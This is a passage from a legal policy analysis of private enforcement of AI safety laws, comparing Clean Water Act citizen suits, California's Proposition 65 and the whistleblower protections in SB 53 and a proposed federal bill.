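Proving injury would be the hardest part. An advocacy group that rates developers' safety practices could rely on *Akins*, since Congress would have given the public a right to the report. After *TransUnion*, the group would also have to show what it or its members could not do without the report. If the group had paid for its own tests of the model, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* suggests that the expense would not count as an injury. A better plaintiff would be a member that needs the report to make a decision, such as a hospital considering whether to let the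 model handle patient records. An organization can generally sue on behalf of a member who has standing if the suit relates to the organization's purpose.

Suing over the danger itself would be harder. Polluting a river harms particular people, such as neighbors who used to fish in it, but the risk that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe falls on almost everyone, and a judge might call it speculative. A plaintiff could therefore have standing to demand the safety report but not to challenge the risks it describes.

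### How many notices and suits there are

Nobody keeps a complete count of citizen suits. Researchers have relied on notices sent to EPA, Justice Department files and court databases, and their totals differ widely. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun review earlier counts by the law professor James May and by Mark Ryan, and add their own from a legal database. Gardner matched Clean Water Act notices with federal court records to see which ones led to suits. Their yearly averages are:

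| Count by | Period | Laws covered | Notices per year | Suits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1995–2002 | Several | 650 | 70 |
| Gardner | 2003–2012 | Clean Water Act | 291 | 111 |
| Ryan | 2007–2016 | Clean Water Act | Not counted | 57 |
| Adelman and Reilly-Diakun | 2001–2016 | Clean Water Act | Not counted | 49 |

Ryan's figure covers only non-federal defendants. It is probably too low, because the Justice Department files he used show only six cases for 2007 to 2009. May also warned that his numbers could be too low.

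All the counts suggest that most notices do not lead to a suit. In Gardner's data, 1,108 of 2,907 notices (38 percent) did. Among the rest, presumably some companies complied or settled privately, some senders dropped weak claims, and regulators took over some cases, but nobody knows the proportions. This makes it impossible to say how much pollution the notices stopped.

Studies also disagree about outcomes. Gardner found that plaintiffs won about half the suits, counting settlements as wins. Ryan found that nearly all the cases he studied ended in court-approved settlements. An earlier study by Kristi Smith, covering 1995 to 2000, put the share of settlements at 52 percent. The studies used different records and definitions, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

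Gardner's rates can be used to roughly check the cost example for Oldham's initiative. If 38 percent of notices lead to suits and plaintiffs win half of those suits, the group in that example would need a fee multiplier of about 2.3 to break even. Federal courts have not allowed such multipliers since *Dague*. A real group might do better, because some companies pay its costs when they settle before a suit.

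Most citizen enforcement comes from organizations that sue repeatedly. More than a third of the notices came from groups that had each sent at least 50 in ten years. In a sample that Adelman and Reilly-Diakun drew from court records, California and Washington State accounted for 40 percent of the suits against polluters, and one sportfishing group had filed 43 of California's 109. Ryan found only one case in New Jersey and none in Michigan. Citizen suits are most common in states whose environmental programs are already strong, although they are supposed to make up for weak regulators. Private suits over AI might follow a similar pattern, with many in California, where developers and advocacy groups are close together, and few elsewhere.

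### Do private suits add to public enforcement?

Groups choose where to sue, so comparing places with many and few citizen suits cannot settle whether the suits replace government action. If groups prefer places with weak regulators, the suits will seem to have caused the weakness. In *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, Langpap and Shimshack (2010) tried to solve this problem by using features of the courts that influence private suits but should not directly influence regulators. They found that private suits led regulators to monitor polluters more but impose significantly fewer sanctions.

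According to Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, the study rested on 54 Clean Water Act cases against publicly owned sewage plants. Regulators may treat a city's sewage plant more gently than a private company, so the result might not apply to AI developers. If it did, a state attorney general might read more safety reports but bring fewer cases. The drop in cases might matter little under section 505, because citizens can seek penalties too. Oldham's plaintiffs could not have, so developers might have paid less in penalties overall.

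Gardner found that in places with many environmental groups, notices were more common where EPA had found fewer violations, which fits the idea that citizens fill gaps in enforcement. But experienced groups were much more likely to follow a notice with a suit where EPA had imposed more penalties. They may have used evidence that EPA had already gathered, or thought its penalties were too small. These are correlations, so they don't show which explanation is right.

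The current federal retreat tests whether private suits can compensate for an inactive government. Reilly (2026), in *Watchdog*, cited Environmental Integrity Project (2026) figures showing that the federal government filed 16 suits against polluters in 2025, compared with 67 in 2021 and 86 in 2017. The project also counted 3,001 facilities in long-running "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act. EPA replied that it had concluded more cases than the Biden administration did in its last year, according to Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA's Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds*. Both claims could be true, because EPA resolves most cases without a lawsuit.

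Citizens seem to be responding slowly so far. Defense lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Fears of EPA Enforcement Dip Spurs Groups to Act as Legal Hounds* had noticed more citizen suits, and one firm's clients received four notices in three weeks. But one of the lawyers said the increase was hard to measure because many groups were still gathering evidence. If the government stopped enforcing an AI law after an election, advocacy groups would probably also need a year or more to take over enforcement.

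### Do groups pick easy targets?

Critics have long said that citizen suits serve the groups that bring them. Greve (1989), in *Environmentalism and bounty hunting*, was among the first, and later described an environmentalist "cartel" that depended on legal fees. On this view, groups choose cases they can prove from a company's own reports, whether or not the pollution is serious. Gardner explains that settlements can also direct money to environmental projects the groups themselves oversee. Neither incentive encourages suits against the worst polluters, who may report badly or not at all.

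Adelman and Reilly-Diakun reply that fees are rarely enough to support even a nonprofit, and that government enforcement actions outnumber citizen suits by at least ten to one. They also argue that environmental groups win more often than other plaintiffs because they select their cases carefully. But picking easy cases would also produce a high success rate, so this does not answer the criticism that the groups sue for easy fees. Gardner's data support the groups better. Highly experienced plaintiffs won about 50 percent of their suits, compared with about 70 percent for one-time plaintiffs. In the most conservative courts, the experienced plaintiffs won only about 12 percent. If they had sued only for easy fees, they should have won more often.

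Some evidence suggests that citizen suits address important problems. In a 1984 study, government officials said that a large share of notices concerned violations that deserved action but that EPA had missed or given low priority. Similarly, Eric Biber and Berry Brosi found in 2010 that the endangered species that outsiders sued to protect faced greater threats, on average, than those the government had chosen itself. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 141 suits over missed deadlines had forced the US Fish and Wildlife Service to delay other duties.

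Under an AI safety law, private plaintiffs could most easily sue over missing documents. Such suits would be reasonable, since the public cannot judge a developer's safety work without those documents. Clean Water Act plaintiffs can also sue over the pollution itself, because permits set numerical limits and polluters publish their own measurements. SB 53 sets no comparable limits on what a model may do, so legislators who want private plaintiffs to enforce more than documentation requirements would need to require measurable commitments and published results.

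### The constitutional challenge

Federal citizen suits may not survive in their present form. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, and on June 16, 2026, the Justice Department intervened in the argument on the company's side. It argued that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, leaves the decision to enforce environmental laws entirely to the executive branch (Jones, 2026, *Citizen Suits Face New Legal Pressure in Court*). In *Steel Co.*, the department had defended the citizens' right to sue.

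Conservative legal activists are pressing similar claims, ABC News reported in *A pillar of environmental enforcement is targeted* (2026). In a Tennessee sewage case, the Pacific Legal Foundation argues that courts should not let outside groups sue over water pollution (Willson, *Tennessee sewage case could reshape who polices polluters*, 2026). In *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases*, King (2026) thought some Supreme Court justices might be receptive. Justice Kennedy left the question open in *Laidlaw*.

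Justice Stevens had addressed the objection in *Steel Co.* and could not see how a citizen suit interfered with the president's duties. The government receives notice and can take over by filing its own case. He also noted that American law has long allowed private people to sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. According to Jones, no judge had ruled on the department's argument by August 20. Law360's *Top 5 Enviro Cases To Watch In The 2nd Half Of 2026* (2026) listed a decision on citizens' power to enforce the Clean Air Act as possible by the end of the year.

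If courts accept the Article II argument against citizen suits, Congress probably could not let advocacy groups enforce a federal AI law on the public's behalf, even with carefully drafted notice and standing provisions. People seeking compensation for their own losses would have a stronger case for being allowed to sue. Article II does not limit the states, so California could still let its residents enforce a state AI law in state court.

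## California's Proposition 65

California has let private parties enforce Proposition 65, a disclosure law, in state court since the late 1980s. Voters approved the ballot initiative in November 1986. It prohibits businesses with ten or more employees from knowingly exposing anyone to listed toxic chemicals without a "clear and reasonable" warning, and from releasing those chemicals into drinking water. The state's list has about 900 chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm.

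Proposition 65 rested on the claim that state agencies had failed to protect people, according to *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), a California Assembly legislative analysis. It therefore let private people sue "in the public interest", even if they had not bought the product or suffered any harm. No other state law comes closer to letting outsiders enforce a frontier developer's duty to disclose risks.

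Under the current statutory text in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), plaintiffs can seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per day for each violation. A company that adds a warning after receiving a notice can still owe penalties for the earlier days, so late compliance usually does not defeat the suit, unlike in *Steel Co.* The company also has the burden of proving that an exposure is too small to need a warning. CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), a California Chamber of Commerce position paper, objects that this leaves defendants "guilty until proven innocent".

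### From notice to settlement

In 2023 the Consumer Advocacy Group, a frequent plaintiff, alleged that a brand of sardines exposed people to cadmium without a warning. In August it sent another notice that added the manufacturer, Century Pacific, according to the California Attorney General's *60 Day Notice 2023-02474* (2023). Proposition 65 requires a plaintiff to notify the company, the attorney general and the local prosecutors, then wait more than 60 days before suing.

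California courts treat mistakes in these notices more leniently than the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Hallstrom*. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports that an appeals court required only substantial compliance with the notice regulations in a case against the company Pancho Villa's, and that several other courts have agreed.

A notice about a missing warning must include a certificate of merit. In it, the plaintiff's lawyer states that an expert has reviewed facts, studies or other data about the exposure, and that the lawyer believes the case is "reasonable and meritorious". *Section 3101* of the California Code of Regulations requires a reasonable basis for the entire case, so evidence of exposure alone is not enough. The supporting evidence, such as laboratory results, goes to the attorney general, who must keep it confidential. The company receives the certificate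 without the evidence.

The attorney general or a local prosecutor can then take over by suing first, because Proposition 65 has a diligent-prosecution bar. But if the group that sent the notice helps with the public case, the prosecutor can ask the court to make the company pay the group's costs and legal fees. Section 505 of the Clean Water Act has no such provision, and an AI law could include one to reward groups that bring good cases to the attorney general.

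The Consumer Advocacy Group sued over the sardines in Alameda County, and no prosecutor's case blocked the suit. The settlement with Century Pacific is dated February 2026, two and a half years after the August 2023 notice.

Under *Section 3003* of the California Code of Regulations, a plaintiff who settles a lawsuit must ask a judge to approve the terms and send the papers to the attorney general at least 45 days before the hearing. The judge must find that any warning complies with the law and that the penalty and legal fees are reasonable. The attorney general can object or negotiate first. In a July 2026 letter about a case against the company Geomar, the California Attorney General (2026) reported asking both sides for revisions and, once they had made them, deciding not to object.

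Many disputes could end without any of this scrutiny, because a settlement needs a judge's approval only after someone has sued. If the company pays during the notice period, the claimant only has to report the settlement to the attorney general, who can publish a letter criticizing it.

### Where the money goes

The state receives 75 percent of any penalty and the private plaintiff keeps 25 percent. California's voters adopted the kind of reward that Congress had left out of the Clean Water Act. A court can award legal fees separately under section 1021.5, but the company usually agrees to pay them in a settlement. Some settlements also include an "additional settlement payment" to the plaintiff, in place of part of the penalty. In another of its cases, the Consumer Advocacy Group was to spend 80 percent of this payment on investigations, product testing and experts, according to the California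 Attorney General's *60 Day Notice 2024-02224*. Such payments can cover investigations that never lead to a fee award, a cost that Oldham's initiative would have left with the plaintiffs.

These are the totals for several years:

| Year | Settlements | Total paid | Share for legal fees and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 582 | $26.2 million | 68% |
| 2017 | 688 | $25.8 million | 76% |
| 2018 | 829 | $35.2 million | 77.5% |
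| 2022 | Over 890 | $26.8 million | Not given |
| 2024 | Over 1,300 | $101.5 million | Not given |

The first two rows come from the California Attorney General's *2015 Summary Report* and *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2017*. In both years, penalties made up 19 percent of the total. Perkins Coie's *Proposition 65 Settlements* analyzed the official data for 2018. The last two rows come from CalChamber, which credits the figures to the attorney general's office. If lawyers received the same share in 2024 as in 2018, they collected about $79 million.

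The average settlement grew from about $30,000 in 2022 to about $78,000 in 2024, though a few very large settlements could account for much of the increase. Enforcement volume seems to have kept rising. Quarterly figures from the product-testing company Bureau Veritas, in *CA Proposition 65* (2025) and its companion bulletins, imply roughly 1,800 settlements and judgments in 2025. Greenberg Traurig counted more than 2,600 notices in about the first half of 2026.

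A small number of lawyers bring a large share of the cases. Two law firms accounted for over 34 percent of the settlements in 2018, according to Perkins Coie. The California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018* groups several individual plaintiffs under one firm, Brodsky & Smith. Five of these plaintiffs reached 78 settlements worth $1.6 million, of which 92 percent went to fees and costs. The plaintiff with the most settlements had 33. Her 25 percent share of the penalties in those cases would have been about $15,000, while the fees and costs came to $658,500.

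The way settlements are negotiated helps explain this imbalance. Suppose a company will pay $40,000 to end a case, and the first draft allocates $10,000 to penalties and $30,000 to fees. Moving $8,000 from penalties to fees costs the company nothing. The plaintiff's side gains $6,000 at the expense of the state, which takes no part in the negotiations. An AI law that gave plaintiffs a share of penalties would create the same incentive, so it would need someone to review settlements on the public's behalf.

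High fees are not always a sign of abuse, because small cases can require a lot of legal work. When the attorney general's own office settled with the seafood seller Jayone in 2025, the company agreed to pay $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026).

### Four rounds of repairs

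The legislature can amend Proposition 65 only by a two-thirds vote of each house, and only to further the law's purposes. It has mostly passed amendments in response to particular abuses.

At first, plaintiffs could send notices in bulk without testing anything, and some companies would pay to avoid a lawsuit. The California Legislature's *SB 471* (2001) introduced the certificate of merit. If a plaintiff loses because there was no exposure, the judge can now inspect the evidence behind the certificate in private. If that evidence had no credible factual basis, the judge must treat the suit as frivolous, which exposes the plaintiff to sanctions.

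An AI law could require certificates of merit only for claims that need expert judgment. A group could reasonably have to consult an expert before accusing a developer of inadequate testing, but not before alleging that a safety report is missing, which anyone can see.

Bars, restaurants and parking garages were easy targets because anyone could walk in and check for the required sign. In 2013 the legislature gave them 14 days to correct four kinds of violation, involving alcohol, chemicals formed by cooking, tobacco smoke and car exhaust. If the business corrects the violation in time and pays a fixed penalty, originally $500 per location, the plaintiff gets a quarter of the penalty but cannot sue or collect legal fees. Public prosecutors can still sue. A business can use this cure only once for the same exposure at the same premises, a limit that Oldham's clause lacked.

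Mass notices have continued, although a plaintiff's share of $125 should discourage them. In 2024 a single plaintiff sent 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica, according to the National Law Review. When the article appeared, five had led to $500 payments. The other restaurants may have had signs, ignored the notice or still been negotiating.

**Weak certificates (2017).** A certificate could formally satisfy the law while resting on poor evidence that the company was not allowed to see. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1583* (2017) requires the attorney general to notify both sides by letter after reviewing the evidence, discussing it with the plaintiff and finding no merit. The letter does not block the suit, but it gives the company a strong reason not to settle. The absence of a letter does not count as an endorsement. Later bills that would have required recent product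 tests or given companies the evidence all failed, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026).

**Settlements that did not help the public (2026).** Attorney General Bonta sponsored AB 2577 after judges approved several settlements that he or his predecessors had opposed. According to his office, one settlement let mercury exposure from Bumble Bee's products increase without a warning. Another, about benzene from propane tanks, provided for warnings that consumers would never see. In a third case, the judge wrote in a tentative ruling that the fees "appear to be excessive" but then approved them.

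Judges who agreed with an objection to a settlement had to accept or reject the whole settlement. When a San Francisco judge refused to approve the fees in a case against Amazon, the rest of the settlement was delayed while the parties renegotiated. From January 2027, a judge can approve the warning and the penalty immediately and decide the fees later, up to the amount in the settlement. The judge must also find that the settlement benefits the public, which it normally does if it reduces exposure or adds a missing warning.

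The Assembly passed the bill 77–0, and the committee analyses list no opponents. Even with these changes, the system depends on the attorney general's office reading what private plaintiffs send it, so a state that creates a private right of action must still pay for public lawyers.

### Did products become safer?

*Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) used blood and urine samples from a national health survey to track 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. California added 11 of them to its Proposition 65 list during that period, and levels of six of those fell nationwide afterward. But levels also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that were not on the list by 2016, so listing cannot explain the whole decline.

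The researchers also compared Californians with other Americans. After a chemical was listed, levels generally changed in parallel in the two groups. The law may have had little effect, or manufacturers may have changed their products nationwide, an effect that a comparison between states would miss. The study's best evidence for the law concerns DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic. After it was listed, private and public enforcers brought actions, companies settled by agreeing to remove it, and levels dropped.

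Some companies appear to have replaced a listed chemical with a similar one. Median levels of bisphenol A (BPA), used in plastics and can linings, fell 15 percent after its listing, while levels of the unlisted bisphenol S (BPS) rose 20 percent. California later listed BPS, and nearly a fifth of the notices in 2025 concerned it, according to Greenberg Traurig. Developers could respond similarly to an AI law with a fixed threshold, for instance by training models just below it.

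Interviews support the view that manufacturers changed their products nationwide. Of 32 business leaders interviewed, 78 percent said the law had prompted companies to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 63 percent said it also affected products they sold outside California, according to the Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025). The sample was small, and executives may like to describe their companies as responsive. The institute took part in both studies and has a stake in the law. It paid for the first study partly with money that plaintiffs had directed to it in place of penalties, as it disclosed in *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.*

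Neither study separates the effect of private suits from that of the list itself. The interviewees said companies disliked putting a cancer warning on a product, and that alone might have been enough to change what some companies did. But a company has much less to fear from a warning requirement if nobody enforces it, and private plaintiffs bring most of the cases.

### The case against the warnings

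CalChamber argues that lawyers use the law to extract settlements from businesses that have harmed nobody, and that customers pay for this through higher prices. It also says that warnings on products with little or no risk lead people to ignore the important ones. The incentives support the second point, because a missing warning can cost a company tens of thousands of dollars, while an unnecessary one brings no penalty. A cautious company will therefore warn whenever it is unsure.

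Supporters can reply that the law has much of its effect before a customer reads anything. The same threat of a suit that produces needless labels also gives manufacturers a reason to remove the chemical. Both effects seem to be real. A company's response depends on how much a warning would hurt its reputation. Where every competitor posts the same sign, as in parking garages, a company has little reason to do more than post it.

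AI disclosures could become boilerplate, as many Proposition 65 warnings have. If plaintiffs could sue over any omitted risk, developers would probably publish long, lawyer-approved lists of everything that might go wrong. A duty to publish specific test results would be harder to satisfy with boilerplate and would let customers compare companies.

### First Amendment limits

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak. Courts generally allow a required disclosure about a product if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, and not too burdensome. California has to justify anything else more strongly, and federal judges have now rejected cancer warnings for at least four substances on its list:

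- *Glyphosate*, a weedkiller. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a permanent injunction against the warning. It found the warning controversial because most regulators had concluded that glyphosate does not cause cancer.
- *Acrylamide*, which forms when people fry or bake certain foods. In 2025 a judge held that the warning was controversial because scientists disagree about the risk from food. The attorney general appealed that June, according to the National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 "Wrapped"* (2026).
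- *Titanium dioxide* in cosmetics. In August 2025 a judge held that the warning was controversial and not purely factual, as Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025) reports.
- *Diethanolamine (DEA)* in cosmetics and personal care products. An industry group argued that it was misleading to describe DEA as "known" to cause cancer when the evidence does not establish this for humans. In June 2026 the attorney general agreed to a permanent injunction.

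Lawyers disagree about what the attorney general conceded in the DEA case. Greenberg Traurig says he conceded that the warning was unconstitutional, but Processing Magazine's *California Proposition 65 judgment strengthens First Amendment protections for manufacturers*, relying on another law firm, says he did not concede the legal arguments. Farella Braun + Martel's *Federal Court Enjoins the California AG from Enforcing Prop 65 Warnings* says the attorney general can ask the court to lift the injunction if the facts or the law change.

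Private plaintiffs had sent more than 1,000 notices about DEA, according to Greenberg Glusker's *A Clean Break*, and filed over 100 lawsuits. The injunction covers the attorney general and anyone "in privity or concert with him", according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026). Perkins Coie's *Federal Court Enjoins Proposition 65 Enforcement for Diethanolamine* reads this as barring new notices and suits by all private enforcers. If that is right, an agreement between one trade group and one public official also ended private enforcement, which is supposed to continue when an official stops enforcing the law.

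SB 53 is less vulnerable than Proposition 65 because it lets developers describe their safety frameworks and tests in their own words instead of prescribing a warning. Requiring every developer to declare its model "known to pose a catastrophic risk" would be much more like requiring the DEA warning, since experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is.

But letting developers choose their own words may not be enough to protect a law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a required assessment of catastrophic risk similarly forces it to take a position on a disputed subject. The state would answer that it is asking about the safety of a product, not political opinions. Requirements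 to publish which tests a developer ran, the results and when incidents occurred would be easier to defend and easier for outsiders to enforce.

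## Employees as enforcers: SB 53 and California's labor code

Outsiders can check whether a frontier developer has published its test results, but usually only people inside the company know whether the results are accurate. Under California law, employees can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a problem, and SB 53 added new rights of this kind. The Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), a state statute passed in 2003, also lets employees sue in the state's name and collect penalties for labor violations that affected coworkers. Whether PAGA extends to SB 53 is an open question.

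### Who can report what

In SB 53, the California Legislature gave the broadest protection to a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody knows yet how many people that includes. In the labor sections, a critical safety incident can be a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that anyone working on information security could therefore qualify. On a narrower reading, only safety staff who work on catastrophic risks would qualify.

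Covered employees can report a violation of SB 53. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Since January 2026, the section has covered reports of SB 53 violations.

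| Person | Violation of SB 53 | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected under section 1102.5 | Not protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior. Early drafts of SB 53 protected these contractors, along with board members and corporate officers. Legislators narrowed the definition of who was protected between September 2 and 5, 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes made to address opponents' concerns. A contractor who works full time for one developer might still persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

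Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing to the San Francisco Public Press, saying that AI companies feared for their trade secrets and that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. The concern about trade secrets is a reason to limit who can receive a report, which SB 53 already does. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, so contractors with the same rights could not have used them to publish trade secrets.

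The San Francisco Public Press also concluded that SB 53 generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. Under the law's wording, however, an employee reporting a danger needs only reasonable cause to believe that it exists. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but they determine who counts as a covered employee, not what that employee may report.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is still a serious obstacle. Unless the company is also breaking a law, an employee has no protection for warning that a model will kill 40 people, cause hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or carry out a huge cyberattack at a human's direction. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot estimate the harm from a new technology that precisely. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and also covers contractors.

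Employees may not know whether SB 53 applies to their employer. The law covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and many companies do not publish how much computing they use. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify, though CalMatters (2025) had described the law as protecting workers at companies like Google and OpenAI.

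### Suing over retaliation

Suppose a safety engineer tells a manager that the company skipped tests it had promised in its safety framework. The company fires the engineer 19 days later, citing poor performance. The engineer has standing because losing a job is a concrete injury, and can sue without giving the company a cure period.

The main difficulty is proving why the company did it. SB 53 divides the burden of proof:

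1. The engineer must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. It need not have been the main reason.
2. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons.

To meet the clear and convincing evidence standard, the company must show a high probability that it would have fired the engineer anyway. If the judge thinks the chance is 60 percent, the company loses, although it would have won under the usual civil standard. The higher standard is fair to the engineer because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives, such as performance reviews and messages between managers.

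A whistleblower's legal protection depends heavily on what she reports, as a recent dispute at OpenAI shows. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a safety executive whom the company fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof could help someone in her position, but only if the law protects the kind of concerns she raised. Harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably have to show that she had reported a suspected violation of some other law.

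The engineer can also ask for a temporary injunction while the case continues, such as an order restoring the job. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the whistleblower rules. In deciding whether temporary relief is just, the judge must consider whether the firing would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company can still discipline the engineer for unrelated conduct.

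If the engineer wins, the court may make the company pay reasonable attorney's fees. SB 53 has no matching provision for a company that wins, so this is one-way fee-shifting. The law is less clear about compensation for the engineer. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that it does not specify back pay or damages, and predicts that companies will contest this in court. The Institute for Law & AI expects that whistleblowers could recover damages. SB 53 preserves remedies under other state laws, and California courts have long allowed employees to sue when an employer fires them for a reason that violates public policy, so the engineer has a good argument for compensation. But Luskin notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so an arbitrator might decide the claim instead of a judge.

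The state Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) predicts that agencies will treat retaliation as a serious obstruction of the law, and suggests that retaliation may affect how they judge a company's safety controls. For a large company, that scrutiny and the engineer's suit would probably deter retaliation much more than the $10,000 penalty.

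### Why winning does not fix the problem

If the engineer wins, the company may have to reinstate the engineer and pay the lost salary, but the judgment does not require it to run the missing tests. The injunction in SB 53's labor sections remedies retaliation and gag rules, and only the attorney general can seek penalties for a breach of the safety framework, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. The engineer could also settle for money without the company changing its safety practices.

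Whether anyone runs the tests therefore depends on what happens to the original report. If the engineer had gone to the attorney general and the office agreed that the company broke its framework, the office could sue for a penalty. A covered employee is also protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but the results of that report are even less certain. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

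The public may not learn what covered employees report, because California's public records law does not apply to their reports, as with incident reports, and the state will produce only an anonymized annual summary. The attorney general can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Covered employees may use the office's whistleblower hotline, where a caller's identity must be kept confidential during the first review of the call, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

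SB 53 also gives companies a chance to correct problems themselves by requiring large frontier developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports and its responses with directors and officers every quarter, except those accused in the report. Directors who receive such a report cannot easily claim later that they were unaware of the concern. However, an employee can use this channel with only a good-faith belief, while winning a retaliation suit requires reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely reported a weakly supported suspicion could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

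SB 53 also prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to the authorities. This addresses part of the complaint about confidentiality agreements that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in a 2024 open letter. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A contract like that would now be illegal if it stopped a covered employee from contacting the attorney general, but SB 53 does not stop a company from paying people not to speak publicly.

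### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would fill many of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties. It would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law connected with AI, and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths required.

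| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Frontier developers | Employers of any size, in any industry |
| Contractors | Not covered | Covered |
| Former workers | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Reports to members of Congress | Unclear | Protected |
| Back pay | Not specified | Double, with interest |
| Attorney's fees for a winning worker | Court may award | Required |
| Forced arbitration | Allowed | Prohibited |

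The difference in back pay could be large. If a fired engineer earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years, the federal bill would provide $1.2 million in back pay, plus interest, reinstatement and other damages. An award of that size would make it easier to find a lawyer willing to wait until the end of the case for payment.

SB 53 offers a faster route to court than the U.S. Senate bill because its plaintiffs can go straight to a state judge for an injunction. Under the Senate bill, a worker must first complain to the Department of Labor and can sue in federal court only if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Neither measure would make an employer fix the danger that the worker reported.

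The Hugging Face hack illustrates the difference in what workers could report. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned a government agency that the test environment was too weak to contain the company's agents. Unless the weakness broke a law, SB 53 would have protected only a covered employee with reason to expect harm above the threshold for catastrophic risk. The federal bill would have required only a reasonable belief that the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

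Twenty-two groups have asked the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The proposal was still pending in August, when Sayidali and colleagues called the defense bill its best chance of reaching a vote. Of the AI bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) that month, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent, had become law.

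### Suing in the state's name

PAGA gives employees a much larger role in enforcement. California's labor agencies could not check every workplace, so the legislature let employees collect civil penalties that would otherwise have depended on the state. A case normally goes through these steps:

1. The employee notifies the employer and the state's Labor and Workforce Development Agency, identifying the Labor Code provisions at issue and the supporting facts.
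2. The agency has 60 days to say whether it will investigate. If the employee hears nothing within 65 days of sending the notice, the employee can sue.
3. If the agency investigates and cites the employer in time, the employee cannot sue on the same facts and legal theory.
4. Otherwise, the employee can seek penalties for violations against coworkers too. A judge must approve any settlement.
5. The state receives 65 percent of the penalties and the affected employees share 35 percent. A winning employee also recovers attorney's fees.

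The agency receives thousands of notices a year and investigates only a small fraction, so the waiting period usually delays a private suit instead of leading to a public one.

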